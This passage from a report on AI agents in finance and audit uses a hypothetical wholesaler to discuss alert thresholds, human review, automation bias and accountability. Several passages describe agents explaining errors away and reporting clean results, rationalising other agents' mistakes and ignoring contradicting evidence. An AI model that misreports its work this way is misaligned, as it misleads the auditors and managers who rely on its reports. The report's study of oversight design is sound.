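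Rules give no probabilities, so researchers have tried ranking the flagged items instead. Svanberg and colleagues describe a study by Rozario and Issa at a US county, where a search for duplicate payments flagged 6,980 items, of which only seven were real duplicates. The researchers scored each item using weights chosen by experienced staff. Four of the seven duplicates were in the top 800, so reviewing only those items would take 200 reviews per duplicate found instead of about 1,000. With so few duplicates, though, the top 800 could easily have contained two or six.

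Li, Chan and Kogan (2016), in *Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment*, went further by updating the scores as auditors reported which items were real errors. Svanberg and colleagues accept that this improved the ranking, but object that auditors find the scores harder to interpret as the system learns. An agent can also learn reviewers' mistakes. If Tarnside's clerks dismiss alerts in a hurry every month end, an agent that learns from them will raise fewer alerts at month end. People should check a sample of the dismissals before the agent learns from any.

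Grouping saves more time than ranking when many alerts have one cause. If a supplier changes its invoice format and the agent raises 30 alerts, one person can deal with all 30 together. Perols and Murthy propose grouping exceptions by the transaction, control, employee or manager they involve. Twelve small alerts about twelve suppliers look unremarkable separately, but grouping them by employee can show that the same clerk set up all twelve suppliers. Grouping should come after detection, so that every item remains visible. Testing only monthly totals would also reduce the number of alerts, but it would miss a £5,000 duplicate in a month's purchases of more than £200 million.

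### Why an external auditor has less freedom

Tarnside's finance department can tighten its agent's setting because the alerts take too long to review, if its managers accept the extra misses. An external auditor may not do so for that reason alone. The FRC's *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics* (2023) rejects changing a test's settings to reduce the work, to match last year's number of results, or to get around data known to be poor. An auditor without enough time should revise the audit plan. This guidance is non-authoritative and covers conventional analytics, not AI, but auditors who use AI have no better reason to ignore possible problems.

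Auditors may change a test that they designed badly. In the FRC's example, a tool checks that every revenue entry matches either cash or a customer's debt, and it flags a large number of sales because people paid with gift cards. The flagged sales are "outliers", results that differ from what the auditor expected. They become "exceptions" only if they still need investigation once the auditor has understood them. The auditor can add gift cards to the expected matches and run the test again, though the gift card balance may then need testing too. A loose rule that flags Tarnside's monthly rent as a duplicate needs the same kind of fix.

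At the loose setting, the audit firm's agent would raise 12,250 alerts a year, which would take more than 2,000 hours to review. The FRC allows auditors to group exceptions by value or by a shared feature such as the date, and then test a sample from each group. The amount left untested in any one line of the financial statements should not exceed materiality.

### Small errors have to be added up

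The cost rule above can justify ignoring a £100 error, but an auditor still has to keep track of it. Suppose Tarnside's auditor sets materiality at £5 million. An agent told to report only material errors would ignore all eight of the £5,000 duplicates each day, and these would total £10 million by the end of the year.

The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the standard on evaluating audit results for US public companies, requires auditors to accumulate every misstatement that is not "clearly trivial" and judge whether the uncorrected ones are material, alone or together. An auditor may set an amount below which errors are trivial, but only if errors that small could not add up to something material, allowing for undetected ones. A limit of £100 would fail this test if Tarnside might have 50,000 such errors.

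The total also has to include an estimate of the errors the auditor missed. If the agent catches 70% of planted duplicates and finds seven real ones a day, the best estimate is that ten occur each day. Suppose Tarnside reverses the seven and the other three stay in the ledger. At three a day, the missed duplicates come to £3.75 million over 250 days. That is below materiality, but an unrelated error of £1.5 million would take the total over £5 million. The PCAOB tells auditors to reconsider their plan when the total approaches materiality, because undetected errors could take it over.

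An audit agent is well suited to this bookkeeping. It can keep running totals by type of error, supplier and account, and raise an alert when a total reaches, say, half of materiality. The record should also show which errors managers corrected. Reversing a duplicate raises Tarnside's profit, while booking a forgotten invoice lowers it. If managers corrected nearly all the duplicates and few of the forgotten invoices, that would be a sign of what the PCAOB calls selective correction, a form of management bias.

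Suspected fraud should produce an alert whatever the sum, because the amount is a poor guide to how serious a fraud is. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, which accompanies the Australian auditing standard on fraud, notes that employees often steal in small amounts. It also treats even a small fraud by senior management as ordinarily material, because of what the fraud implies about the people who run the company's controls.

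### Transactions that are only half finished

An agent that checks records every few minutes sees many transactions before they are complete. Suppose 100 of Tarnside's invoices arrive each day before the warehouse has entered their delivery notes, and the warehouse enters 95 of those notes within two working days. An agent that reports missing notes immediately will raise 100 alerts a day, while one that waits two working days will raise only the five for notes that are still missing.

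How long an agent waits before alerting someone should depend on what could happen in the meantime. An alert about a changed bank account should go out immediately, but one about a missing delivery note can wait until the day before payment. If the note arrives before then, ordinary software can confirm the match and close the item, leaving a record that it was open. The record is useful because a supplier whose notes are late every week may have a problem that no single invoice would show.

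At the year end, a delay between invoice and delivery may itself indicate an error. If Tarnside books an invoice on 30 December for goods that arrive on 4 January, the documents will match by the time anyone looks, but the purchase may be in the wrong year. For the first and last weeks of the financial year, the agent should compare the dates as well as the documents.

### Staff who learn the thresholds

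People who process transactions soon notice what triggers an alert. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a purchasing system that flags transactions over $50,000 and suppliers less than two years old. A payment of $49,999 to a supplier that has been on the books for 25 months triggers neither alert.

A dishonest clerk at Tarnside could work out such limits from the alerts alone. Suppose the agent flags any invoice over £1,000 from a new supplier with no matching order. A clerk who has invented a supplier could submit six invoices for £900 instead of one for £5,400. A running total for each new supplier would catch this, as would a search for amounts clustered just under the limit.

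Random checks are harder to plan around. If someone reviews one in 20 of the new suppliers' invoices below the limit, the chance of picking at least one of the clerk's is 26% after six invoices and 46% after twelve. In Dauksas and No's (2016) framework for selecting audit items, auditors may similarly sample the items their model did not flag to see whether it is missing anything. Tarnside should also not tell the staff whose work the agent checks what its exact settings are. It can still tell them which kinds of error the agent looks for, so that honest staff can avoid them.

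It is hard to say how much gaming occurs. Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler (2008), in *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*, reported on how managers respond to being monitored, but the journal retracted the article in 2015, so it is not reliable evidence.

### When an alert could reach the suspect

If the clerk who entered the packaging supplier's false bank details was working with the fraudster, sending the alert to that clerk would give them time to delete the email or invent an explanation.

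The agent should therefore check who created, changed and approved the record, and not send the alert to any of them, including the clerk's manager if the manager approved the change. Restricting the recipients does little good if those people can still see the alert in a shared queue, or its title in a calendar or chat channel. A request for evidence can also warn them, so an auditor who needs the clerk's file on one supplier could ask for the files on a dozen recent bank changes to make the request look routine.

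The problem is worse when the agent suspects a senior person. The audit firm's agent normally reports suspected fraud to Tarnside's finance director, which would be a mistake if the finance director approved the false supplier. The PCAOB points out that a misstatement involving senior management may indicate a wider problem even if the amount is small. Suspicions about senior managers should go to the audit partner, who can take them to the chair of the audit committee. Money-laundering law may also restrict what anyone can tell the suspect, so the firm should take legal advice on these messages before it switches them on.

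Auditors will also be less able to leave fraud matters until the end of the audit. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, has revised its standard on fraud to require auditors to raise such matters with the client's management and board at appropriate times throughout the audit (*ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025). The revised standard applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (Accounting Academy, *IAASB Newly Revised ISA 240*). If Tarnside's financial year starts in January, its 2027 audit would be the first under the new rule.

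### Who receives which alert, and what happens if nobody answers

An alert should go to someone who understands the flagged item, has the authority to act on it, and had no part in creating it. A possible scheme for Tarnside's two agents is below.

| Alert | First recipient | Answer due | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance agent: likely duplicate or wrong price | A clerk who did not book the invoice | The day before payment | Head of accounts payable |
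| Finance agent: changed bank account | Head of accounts payable, unless involved in the change | Before the next payment run | Finance director |
| Either agent: suspected fraud by an employee | Finance director | Within two hours | Chair of the audit committee |
| Auditor's agent: suspicion involving the finance director | Audit partner, who informs the chair of the audit committee | Same day | Another partner at the audit firm |
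| Auditor's agent: ordinary error | Audit team, for its periodic report | Within a week | Audit manager |
| Auditor's agent: running total at half of materiality | Audit manager | Within a week | Audit partner |

The deadline should fall before the money leaves, with enough time for the second person to act. If the payment run starts at 17:00, a two-hour deadline on an alert sent at 16:50 is too late. The finance agent may be able to hold the payment in the meantime, but no agent should treat silence as approval. The countdown should stop only when the recipient records a decision and a reason, not when they open the alert, since people often open messages and forget them.

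Escalation can also move the overload to a busier person. If the clerks leave ten of the day's 49 alerts unanswered, the head of accounts payable has an hour and 40 minutes of reviews to do on top of the usual work. Occasional escalations show that the system works, but if there are ten a day, Tarnside needs more reviewers or a stricter setting. Tarnside can test escalation by sending a trial alert while the first recipient is on leave and checking whether anyone answers before the payment run.

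## Deciding what a person must review before the agent acts

An alert leaves the decision to the person who receives it. If the agent can also act on the problem, whoever sets it up must decide which actions a person has to review first. This applies even to an external auditor's agent that never changes the client's records, because nobody can take back a request that has reached the wrong person. AB magazine reports that EY's agents can already help to raise review notes and start requests to clients.

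### Four arrangements

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action. Tarnside's finance agent finds that invoice 1047/A duplicates INV-1047 and drafts a reversal, which stays out of the ledger until a clerk approves it. The approval should cover only the exact entry the clerk saw. If the agent then changes the amount, or the warehouse records a second delivery while the draft is waiting, the connector should cancel the approval and ask again.

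Managers can instead approve a class of actions in advance. Tarnside's head of accounts payable might authorise the agent to hold any payment if the supplier's bank account differs from the one Tarnside last paid. Nobody reviews each hold beforehand, so the head of accounts payable has to judge the rule itself. Before approving it, they should run it on last year's invoices and read the list of payments it would have held. If 390 of 400 held payments were to suppliers who had changed banks, the rule may still be worth having, but Tarnside would know roughly how many legitimate payments it would delay.

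A third option is to delay the action so that a person can veto it. Suppose the agent drafts an email to the supplier, at the address in Tarnside's records, asking for a credit note for 1047/A. The email waits in a queue for two hours, during which anyone on the accounts team can stop it. If nobody stops it, the staff may have read it and agreed, or they may not have seen it. Managers should therefore approve this type of message in advance, and the two hours should run only while a named person is on duty.

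Finally, the agent can act at once and a person can review the action afterwards. At 15:00 the head of accounts payable reviews the day's holds and releases the mistaken ones before the 17:00 payment run. Tarnside can combine this with the rule about bank accounts, so that a manager approves the class of holds in advance and checks each hold the same day.

### Choosing between them

PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026), which covers AI agents in general, recommends more human oversight as an agent's autonomy and the consequences of its actions increase. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which arrangement Tarnside should use for a particular action. Tarnside can usually decide that by answering four questions.

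Whether a person must review an action first depends partly on whether Tarnside can undo it. Tarnside can release a hold in seconds and cancel a ledger entry with another entry, but it can't unsend an email, and it may never recover a payment. Undoing an entry also gets harder with time. Once the finance director has shown the month's figures to the bank, Tarnside has to correct the bank's copy as well as the ledger.

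The amount at stake depends on how often the agent is wrong as well as on the size of each item. At the strict alert setting, ten of the 17 invoices that Tarnside's agent flags each day are valid. If the agent reversed all 17, it would remove about £50,000 of genuine debts from the ledger every day. A rule limited to exact copies of an invoice would produce far fewer mistakes, so managers could reasonably let the agent act on it with less review.

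Whether a person must review an action first depends partly on how fast the harm from a mistake could grow. One mistaken hold delays one supplier, but if a faulty update made every bank account look new, the agent could hold the whole day's payments within minutes, long before the 15:00 review. Review afterwards is therefore safe only with a limit on how much the agent can do in the meantime, such as the daily cap on holds in Tarnside's permissions.

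Review before the agent acts helps only if the reviewer can tell right from wrong in the time available. A clerk can usually compare two invoices and a delivery note in ten minutes, but checking that a new bank account is genuine takes a phone call to the supplier, who may not answer until the next day. An "approve" button with a ten-minute deadline would add a person's name to that decision without improving it. Holding the payment is better because it gives someone time to call.

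Some reviewers lack the knowledge to judge a decision, however much time they have. A clerk in accounts payable is unlikely to know how much of Tarnside's old stock will never sell, so the agent should send a proposed write-down to someone who does. The FRC warns that a person who does not understand the task or lacks the technical knowledge can make an AI tool's output deficient through their decision at a control point.

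| Action by the finance agent | Can Tarnside undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Can a reviewer judge it in time? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment to a changed bank account | Yes, in seconds | A late payment; grows over days | Only after a phone call | Class approved in advance, review the same day |
| Reverse a likely duplicate | Yes, with another entry | A wrong balance, £5,000 on average; grows once others use the figures | Yes, in about ten minutes | Approval of each action |
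| Ask a supplier for a credit note | No | Some embarrassment | Yes, in a minute or two | Class approved in advance, two-hour delay for a veto |
| Release a held payment | Often not | Loss of the whole amount, at once | Only after a phone call | A person does it |

### Reviewing the result and overseeing the steps

The FRC distinguishes review, which means checking the tool's final output, from oversight, which takes place while an agent is still working. During oversight, a person may examine an intermediate result, authorise the agent to continue, or choose what it does next. This happens at control points, which the system's designers can tie to an event or a limit. The agent might stop when it has finished a certain stage, before it takes a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity.

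Suppose the external auditor's agent is testing a year of Tarnside's purchases, and the warehouse moved to a new system in June. The agent uses only the old system's delivery notes. If the auditor reviews nothing until the agent finishes, about half of the 500,000 invoices appear to have no delivery, and the agent has to redo the work. If the agent explained the gap away and reported a clean result, the auditor might never notice the mistake. A control point just after the agent chose its sources would probably catch it in a few minutes. The FRC likewise notes that an early error can multiply through later steps and force the firm to repeat an entire workflow.

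A final review is still needed after a person has overseen the agent's work, because a system can produce sensible results at every step and never combine them into an answer to the original question. The FRC says the final reviewer should consider whether the output is complete, accurate, internally consistent and in line with what the reviewer knows about the company. The reviewer may also need to form an independent view of some or all of it. The amount of checking needed depends on how the auditor will use the output, and the FRC works through two very different cases.

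### Board minutes, which the auditor still reads

In the first case, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings to help the auditor look for risks. The software divides the minutes into numbered passages. A language model then summarises each meeting, identifies themes across all the meetings, and merges the results. It must cite the passage behind every point and include matters even when their relevance is unclear.

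The auditor then reads the minutes in full. If the summary conflicts with what the auditor already knew about the company, or affects the risk assessment, the auditor must study the cited passages more closely. The fictional firm in the example considered whether a more complex system could justify a lighter review. It decided that current models might not be consistent enough, and that having someone read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence in the summary.

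If the auditor reads everything anyway, a summary improves the quality of the review much more than it saves time. The FRC expects it to direct the auditor's attention to the important parts and perhaps reveal something the auditor would have missed. That seems enough to justify an inexpensive tool, but reading twelve sets of minutes at 20 minutes each takes four hours with or without a summary.

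The order of reading also matters, although the example does not specify it. An auditor who starts with the summary may then read the minutes looking for the points it mentions. The check is more independent if the auditor reads the minutes first, lists the important matters and then compares the list with the summary. The whole review still takes four hours.

This arrangement works because board minutes are short. It would be useless for Tarnside's invoices, since checking every one by hand would take the 83,000 hours that the agent was supposed to save.

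### Contracts, where the tool decides when to ask

The second case concerns revenue. An auditor usually tests a sample of sales contracts, and the tool chooses the ones most likely to cause errors in the accounts. A language model extracts the relevant terms from every contract. Some terms are clear signs of risk, such as a refund clause or an unusually long duration. Others need interpretation, such as those that determine whether control of the goods passes to the customer gradually or all at once. A conventional program turns the results into a score for each contract, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

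The auditor considers whether the selection as a whole fits what the team knows about the company and watches for signs of misclassified contracts while testing the chosen ones, but no one checks each contract's classification. Otherwise, a person becomes involved only when the model flags something for human judgment. Its prompts are written so that it does this when it is not confident about what to extract or how to evaluate it.

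This makes good use of an auditor's time, because a person reviews the difficult contracts and nobody has to approve hundreds of easy ones. But it depends on the model flagging the cases where it might be wrong. In the FRC's board minutes case, the firm warns its staff that the tool tends to sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong. Testing the contract tool with deliberately ambiguous contracts shows whether it flags the kinds of ambiguity the testers thought of. Such tests may miss the more dangerous case, in which the model misreads a contract without detecting any ambiguity.

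Suppose Tarnside has 400 customer contracts and the tool would misclassify 20 of them. It flags 30 contracts for human review, including 12 of those 20, whereas a random pick of 30 would include only one or two. That still leaves eight misclassified contracts among the 370 that nobody has been asked to review. The auditor will discover a safe contract marked as risky when testing it, but may never read a risky contract marked as safe, because it drops out of the sample.

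An audit firm can reduce this problem by also requiring human review for reasons that don't depend on the model's confidence. Ordinary software can send a contract to a person if it is very large, lacks a standard section, or uses a format that was not in the tests. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK also recommends building a rules-based tool alongside the AI. He served on the working group that contributed to the FRC's guidance.

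A second model, preferably from another developer, can also classify the contracts, with a person resolving every disagreement. The FRC suggests combining models in this way because they have different abilities and biases. If the second model correctly classified five of the eight contracts behind Tarnside's hidden errors, those five would reach a person and three errors would remain. But two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, in which case fewer errors would reach a person.

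A random check of the contracts the tool did not ask about is worth doing, but it catches fewer errors than one might expect. If the auditor read one in ten of these 370 contracts, there would be a 43% chance of finding none of the eight errors in them.

### What experiments show about reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

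Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

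*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

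Comparing two invoices is easier than reading an X-ray, so a clerk at Tarnside should do better than these doctors if the alert includes the source documents. But the effects were large enough that it is unwise to assume a trained person will catch an agent's mistakes.

Auditors can also trust a machine too little. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. They told some auditors that it came from their firm's AI system and others that the same evidence came from a human specialist. Those who thought it came from the AI proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figures. The difference was greater when the client had based its estimate on fairly objective inputs.

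The same audit team can trust an agent too much in some cases and too little in others. An auditor may accept an agent's report that everything is in order, because that saves work, and discount its report of a large error, because that would mean an argument with the client. A firm should therefore count the correct findings its reviewers reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. Reviewers should also give a reason whether they accept or reject a finding. If only rejections need an explanation, accepting everything takes the least work.

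Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, told ICAEW it was disappointing to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph" of the FRC guidance. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the FRC mentions the problem in at least four other places, though each mention is short. The FRC tells firms to train staff in strategies for avoiding automation bias but doesn't describe any, and the trial in Pakistan suggests that training alone may not be enough.

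Changes in junior auditors' work could make this worse. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch professional body for IT auditors, told AB magazine that juniors will increasingly judge an AI system's findings instead of doing reconciliations and document reviews themselves. Juniors used to learn from those tasks. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced people were the most easily misled, so firms may be assigning the review to the staff least ready for it.

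### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human approval argue that it stops working when people have too much to approve. Suppose Tarnside lets its agent draft 100 small ledger corrections a day, such as moving a cost to the right account, and 98 of them are right. Checking one properly takes ten minutes, so checking all 100 would take nearly 17 hours. The clerk who approves them has two hours, or 72 seconds for each correction. After a few weeks in which almost every draft is right, the clerk starts to approve them without opening the documents.

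Tarnside then has the same two errors a day as it would without the clerk, and it pays for two hours of the clerk's time. Its log also makes it appear that a person approved every entry, so an auditor who relied on it would be relying on a control that does not exist. The problem is likely to grow. CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* reports that Will Bible, who leads digital products for Deloitte's audit practice, expects the volume of items to increase for everyone as AI lets auditors look at more data.

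One response is to have fewer control points and review each more carefully. Tarnside's managers could approve the most routine types of correction in advance, which might cover 80 of the 100. The clerk would then have six minutes for each of the other 20. A full check takes ten minutes, but six is enough to open the documents. Tarnside can also group corrections that share a cause, as it does with alerts.

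This works only if managers choose the 80 well. Good candidates are corrections that are small, easy to reverse and almost always right in tests, not ones that are merely tedious to check.

Managers can also test the reviewers with planted errors, as an audit firm tests its agent. They add wrong drafts to the clerk's queue, and the connector blocks those drafts from reaching the ledger. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that are not in the bag. If the clerk catches six of ten planted errors in a month, the best estimate is that four in ten real errors also get through. With only ten tests, however, the clerk's true catch rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so Tarnside would need several months of results before it could judge the clerk. The clerk should know from the start that the queue contains tests.

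A third response is independent re-performance, in which a person does the agent's task without seeing its answer and then compares the two. This removes the kind of suggestion that misled the radiologists, but it is slow. Someone who re-performed five of the 100 corrections each day would spend 50 minutes a day and find one error every ten days on average. Still, like random checks of the agent, it can reveal unexpected kinds of error, and it keeps staff in practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

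The approval log offers an easy way to spot rushed reviews. If a clerk gave 100 approvals in 20 minutes, they spent an average of 12 seconds on each and cannot have compared the documents. A high approval rate proves little unless errors were planted for the clerk to catch, because the agent may have been right every time.

The critics are right about approval of every action at high volume, but that does not justify letting an agent act without any review, because the clerk can spend the two hours on cases where a person makes a difference. If tests show that a reviewer catches few errors and nothing improves the result, Tarnside should treat the agent as acting alone and restrict it accordingly. PwC's *The new internal audit* (2026) recommends that audit leaders "deliberately design where human judgment enters the workflow", on the grounds that judgment is becoming scarcer than the capacity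 to carry out tests.

### Who answers for mistakes

In the UK, the audit firm and the Responsible Individual, the person authorised to sign the audit report on the firm's behalf, are accountable for an agent's work on an audit. When the regulator published its guidance, it said that "the human auditor is always accountable" and that the guidance did not change this (FRC, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). An auditor cannot pass the blame to the agent or to the company that supplied the model.

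International standards support the same conclusion. ISA 220 (Revised), which covers quality management in a single audit, gives the engagement partner overall responsibility for the quality of the work. The partner keeps that responsibility even when assigning tasks to others, and must direct and supervise the team and review its work. The standard counts people who perform audit procedures as members of the team and treats software as a resource the team uses. It also lists automation bias among the things that can weaken an auditor's professional scepticism, the habit of questioning evidence.

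In the United States, the PCAOB's AS 1201 makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and for supervising the people who work on it. Other team members can help supervise. Supervisors must explain the objectives of the work to staff, tell them to report significant issues, and review their work. The amount of supervision depends partly on the risk of a material error and on each person's knowledge and ability.

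These duties assume a human assistant. A partner can judge a new graduate's ability from training, past work and conversation, but has to judge an agent's from its certification tests. An agent also reports something strange only if it is designed to, while a graduate will usually mention it. The partner is still responsible if the agent passes a false invoice that the team member using it had no time to check. Each control point should therefore have a named reviewer with enough time to do the work, and the partner should know who that is.

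Audit standards don't apply to the agent that Tarnside's finance department runs. Tarnside's directors are responsible for the company's accounting records, whether a clerk or an agent makes the entries.

Auditors and regulators agree more on who is accountable than on what counts as adequate supervision. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports on discussions with 243 participants from several stakeholder groups, where people called ISA 220 and the related standard for firms a strong foundation but asked for more practical clarity about AI.

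US regulators have so far offered more concerns and plans than detailed guidance. In November 2025 George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, asked how to keep a "human-in-the-loop or possibly more appropriately, a human-in-the-lead" (PCAOB, *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*). CAQ (2025) reports that he also ruled out a "wait and see" approach. In PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member argued that unclear rules could drive firms back to less effective manual methods, and asked for guidance on validating models, documentation and quality control.

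A month later, Botic warned an accounting conference that reliance on agentic AI could threaten auditors' scepticism and judgment, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI*. Botic also said junior auditors would need new ways to learn those skills.

The PCAOB's next chair, Jim Logothetis, said at a meeting in April 2026 that "the firms are ahead of us" and that the PCAOB had "just started thinking about" training its inspectors on AI, according to CFO Brew. The PCAOB has since asked the public whether it should update its auditing standards for AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB requests public comment on strategic priorities in first open meeting*. For now, US audit firms have to work out for themselves how many control points AS 1201 requires, and an inspector may later disagree.

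### PwC's stated safeguards

PwC has published unusually broad commitments on human review. According to its *Experience beyond numbers*, the firm pilots and validates new tools before deploying them, and its professionals direct, supervise and review every use and make "every judgment, conclusion, and signoff". In *Our focus on audit quality*, Byrne and Griggs (2026) repeat that decisions and conclusions remain human-led.

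Shawn Panson, who leads the transformation of PwC's US audit practice, told the PCAOB's investor advisory group in April 2026 that PwC builds its own agents and controls the data that goes into them, according to CFO Brew. He said a monitoring tool measures their performance every day and lets users see what an AI tool did at any point. PwC also tells the PCAOB when it uses AI tools in an audit and has demonstrated them to inspectors. These safeguards are useful, especially the record of past actions, which a reviewer can use to reconstruct how an agent reached a wrong answer.

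The promise that people make every judgment is harder to assess. PwC's *AI agents are here—and they're transforming finance and reporting* (2025) describes agents that split an audit procedure into tasks, carry them out autonomously and give the auditor "suggested conclusions" to review. An auditor who accepts a suggested conclusion has formally made the judgment, but may not have thought it through. That depends on how much time the auditor has and whether the auditor formed a view before reading the suggestion. PwC's public pages cover neither.

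Training is another weak point. PwC reports that its auditors received more than 50,000 hours of AI training in its 2025 financial year. It reported more than 18,000 people in its audit teams in 2026, so the average was roughly three hours each. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice.

PwC Australia's *AI-native audit* describes a new audit platform whose agents are "constantly scanning, analysing, and responding in real time" while auditors stay "fully in the loop". Both can be true if the agents only send alerts, or if they wait for a person to review any other action before they take it. A client considering such a platform should ask which actions wait for review, who reviews each one, and what share of deliberately planted errors those reviewers catch.

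## Errors from acting before review, and how to limit and reverse them

When an agent acts before review, its mistakes stay in Tarnside's records until somebody notices them, and other people and programs use those records in the meantime. A false alert wastes ten minutes of a clerk's time, but a wrong entry can affect a supplier's balance, a cash forecast and a report to the bank.

### How one wrong action leads to others

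Suppose Tarnside lets its finance agent post reversals without approval, and the agent reverses invoice 1047/A as a duplicate. The supplier had made two deliveries, but the warehouse had lost the second delivery note. The ledger now understates what Tarnside owes by £5,000. At the month end, a second agent compares the ledger with the supplier's statement and records the £5,000 difference as the supplier's mistake. A third agent leaves the payment out of the cash forecast. The supplier, still unpaid, stops delivering. Tarnside then has to correct the ledger, the reconciliation and the forecast, and persuade the supplier to resume deliveries.

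KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents in preparing their accounts, calls these "cascading effects". It warns that an agent may rationalise another agent's wrong output, or rely on it unknowingly, because checking other agents' work may not be part of its task. Tarnside's second agent had to explain a difference, and a mistake by the supplier was a plausible explanation.

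The FRC uses three terms for errors that arise when the parts of an AI system work together. Amplification means that a small error grows as later steps process it, as the wrong reversal did. Information distortion means that content changes as it passes from step to step, even if each step works properly. For example, a supplier writes that 1047/A replaces INV-1047 except for one pallet, which it will bill separately. One component shortens this to "1047/A replaces INV-1047", the next records a duplicate, and the exception for the pallet is lost. Interface risk means that components fail to communicate as intended. If the agent and the accounting system follow different rules on whether a reversal needs a minus sign, an entry meant to cut the debt from £10,000 to £5,000 could raise it to £15,000.

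Ordinary software can catch the sign error by comparing the new balance with the one the agent expected. Distortion is harder to catch because every figure may look valid. The FRC suggests removing unnecessary steps, since each is another chance for an error to grow or for information to change. It also helps if later steps read the supplier's original email instead of a summary.

*Staying on Task* (2026), which tests whether models can repeat simple operations over long inputs, describes an agent that reconciles 20,000 invoice lines with purchase orders. If the agent loses its place, it may apply every later decision to the wrong record. If Tarnside's agent dropped invoice 360 of the day's 2,000 and shifted the rest by one line, it would mishandle 1,640 invoices. The number and total value of invoices might still look almost right. A better check is to carry the invoice number through every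 step and reject any result whose number does not match.

An AI agent's error may start long before anyone can see it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of which were answering research questions. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before it showed in the result was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents came across evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model classified the runs. The sample contains only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents fail. They do suggest that a person who looks only at the last few steps will often miss the cause.

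### Correct fixes that destroy evidence

An agent can also do harm when its correction is right. Suppose it finds the false bank details for the packaging supplier and overwrites them with the old account number. The next payment will go to the right place, but Tarnside may have lost the fraudster's account number, which the bank and the police would want. If the system keeps no history of the field, Tarnside has also lost the record of which clerk entered the false details and when.

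Duplicates raise a similar problem. If the agent deleted the six it finds each day, 1,500 errors a year would disappear from the ledger. An auditor examining the ledger in January would find very few duplicates and might conclude that Tarnside's staff rarely book an invoice twice. The balances would be right, but the auditor would overestimate how well the company's own controls work. The agent should therefore copy each record before changing it, to a place where it cannot edit or delete the copy.

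### Agents that check their own corrections

After reversing 1047/A, the agent might run its duplicate test again. The test would find one invoice for £5,000 and pass. It would also pass if 1047/A were a valid bill, because the second invoice has gone from the ledger either way. A pass therefore shows that the agent posted the reversal, but not that Tarnside owed only £5,000.

A useful check of an agent's correction needs evidence that the agent did not rely on when making it. The supplier's monthly statement is a good choice because the supplier prepares it from its own books. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but none of the responses removed the error. They concluded that independent reviewers who read the neglected evidence could have caught most of the failures.

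The FRC accepts that a model can usefully review its own output if the second prompt sets different priorities. But KPMG points out that people in a team bring different views, whereas a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once. Tarnside's finance agent and its external auditor's agent may both misread the same email if they use the same language model, even though the two organisations are independent.

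### One mistake repeated across clients

A human auditor who misunderstands a rule makes the mistake in a few audits, but an agent that a firm uses on 100 audits can make it in all of them within a day. Comparing the audit files would not reveal the mistake, because every file would contain it.

An agent that can act on live systems could do much more damage. Suppose Tarnside's finance agent comes from a company that also supplies 199 similar wholesalers, and each of the 200 pays 2,000 invoices a day. If a faulty update made the agents treat every bank account as new, they could hold 400,000 payments worth £2 billion in one day. A haulier that works for 20 of those wholesalers might receive nothing from any of them.

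The supplier should release each update to a few clients first and wait long enough for errors to appear. Updating five clients on Monday and the rest a week later would limit the first week's failures to those five. But urgent security fixes can't always wait a week, and the first five clients may not include one with an unusual accounting system.

### A goal that changes during a long run

An agent that works for days repeatedly summarises its own history to save space, and these summaries can omit part of an instruction. For example, an agent might be told to hold a payment to a new bank account "unless a manager has confirmed the account by telephone". If a summary shortens this to "hold payments to new accounts", the agent will start to hold payments to accounts that a manager has confirmed.

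The risk of losing a condition grows with each summary the agent writes. If each summary has a 1% chance of dropping the exception, and the agent writes ten a day, the exception has a 13% chance of surviving 20 working days (0.99^200). The real rate could be much lower or higher than 1%.

The FRC suggests requiring the system to keep a record of its goal, current state and main intermediate results. *YC-Bench*, a test in which 12 models each ran a simulated company, offers some support for keeping such a record. Each model had a notepad, which was its only way to keep information after the software cut off older text. Use of the notepad was the strongest predictor of success. This is only a correlation, and a better model may also take better notes.

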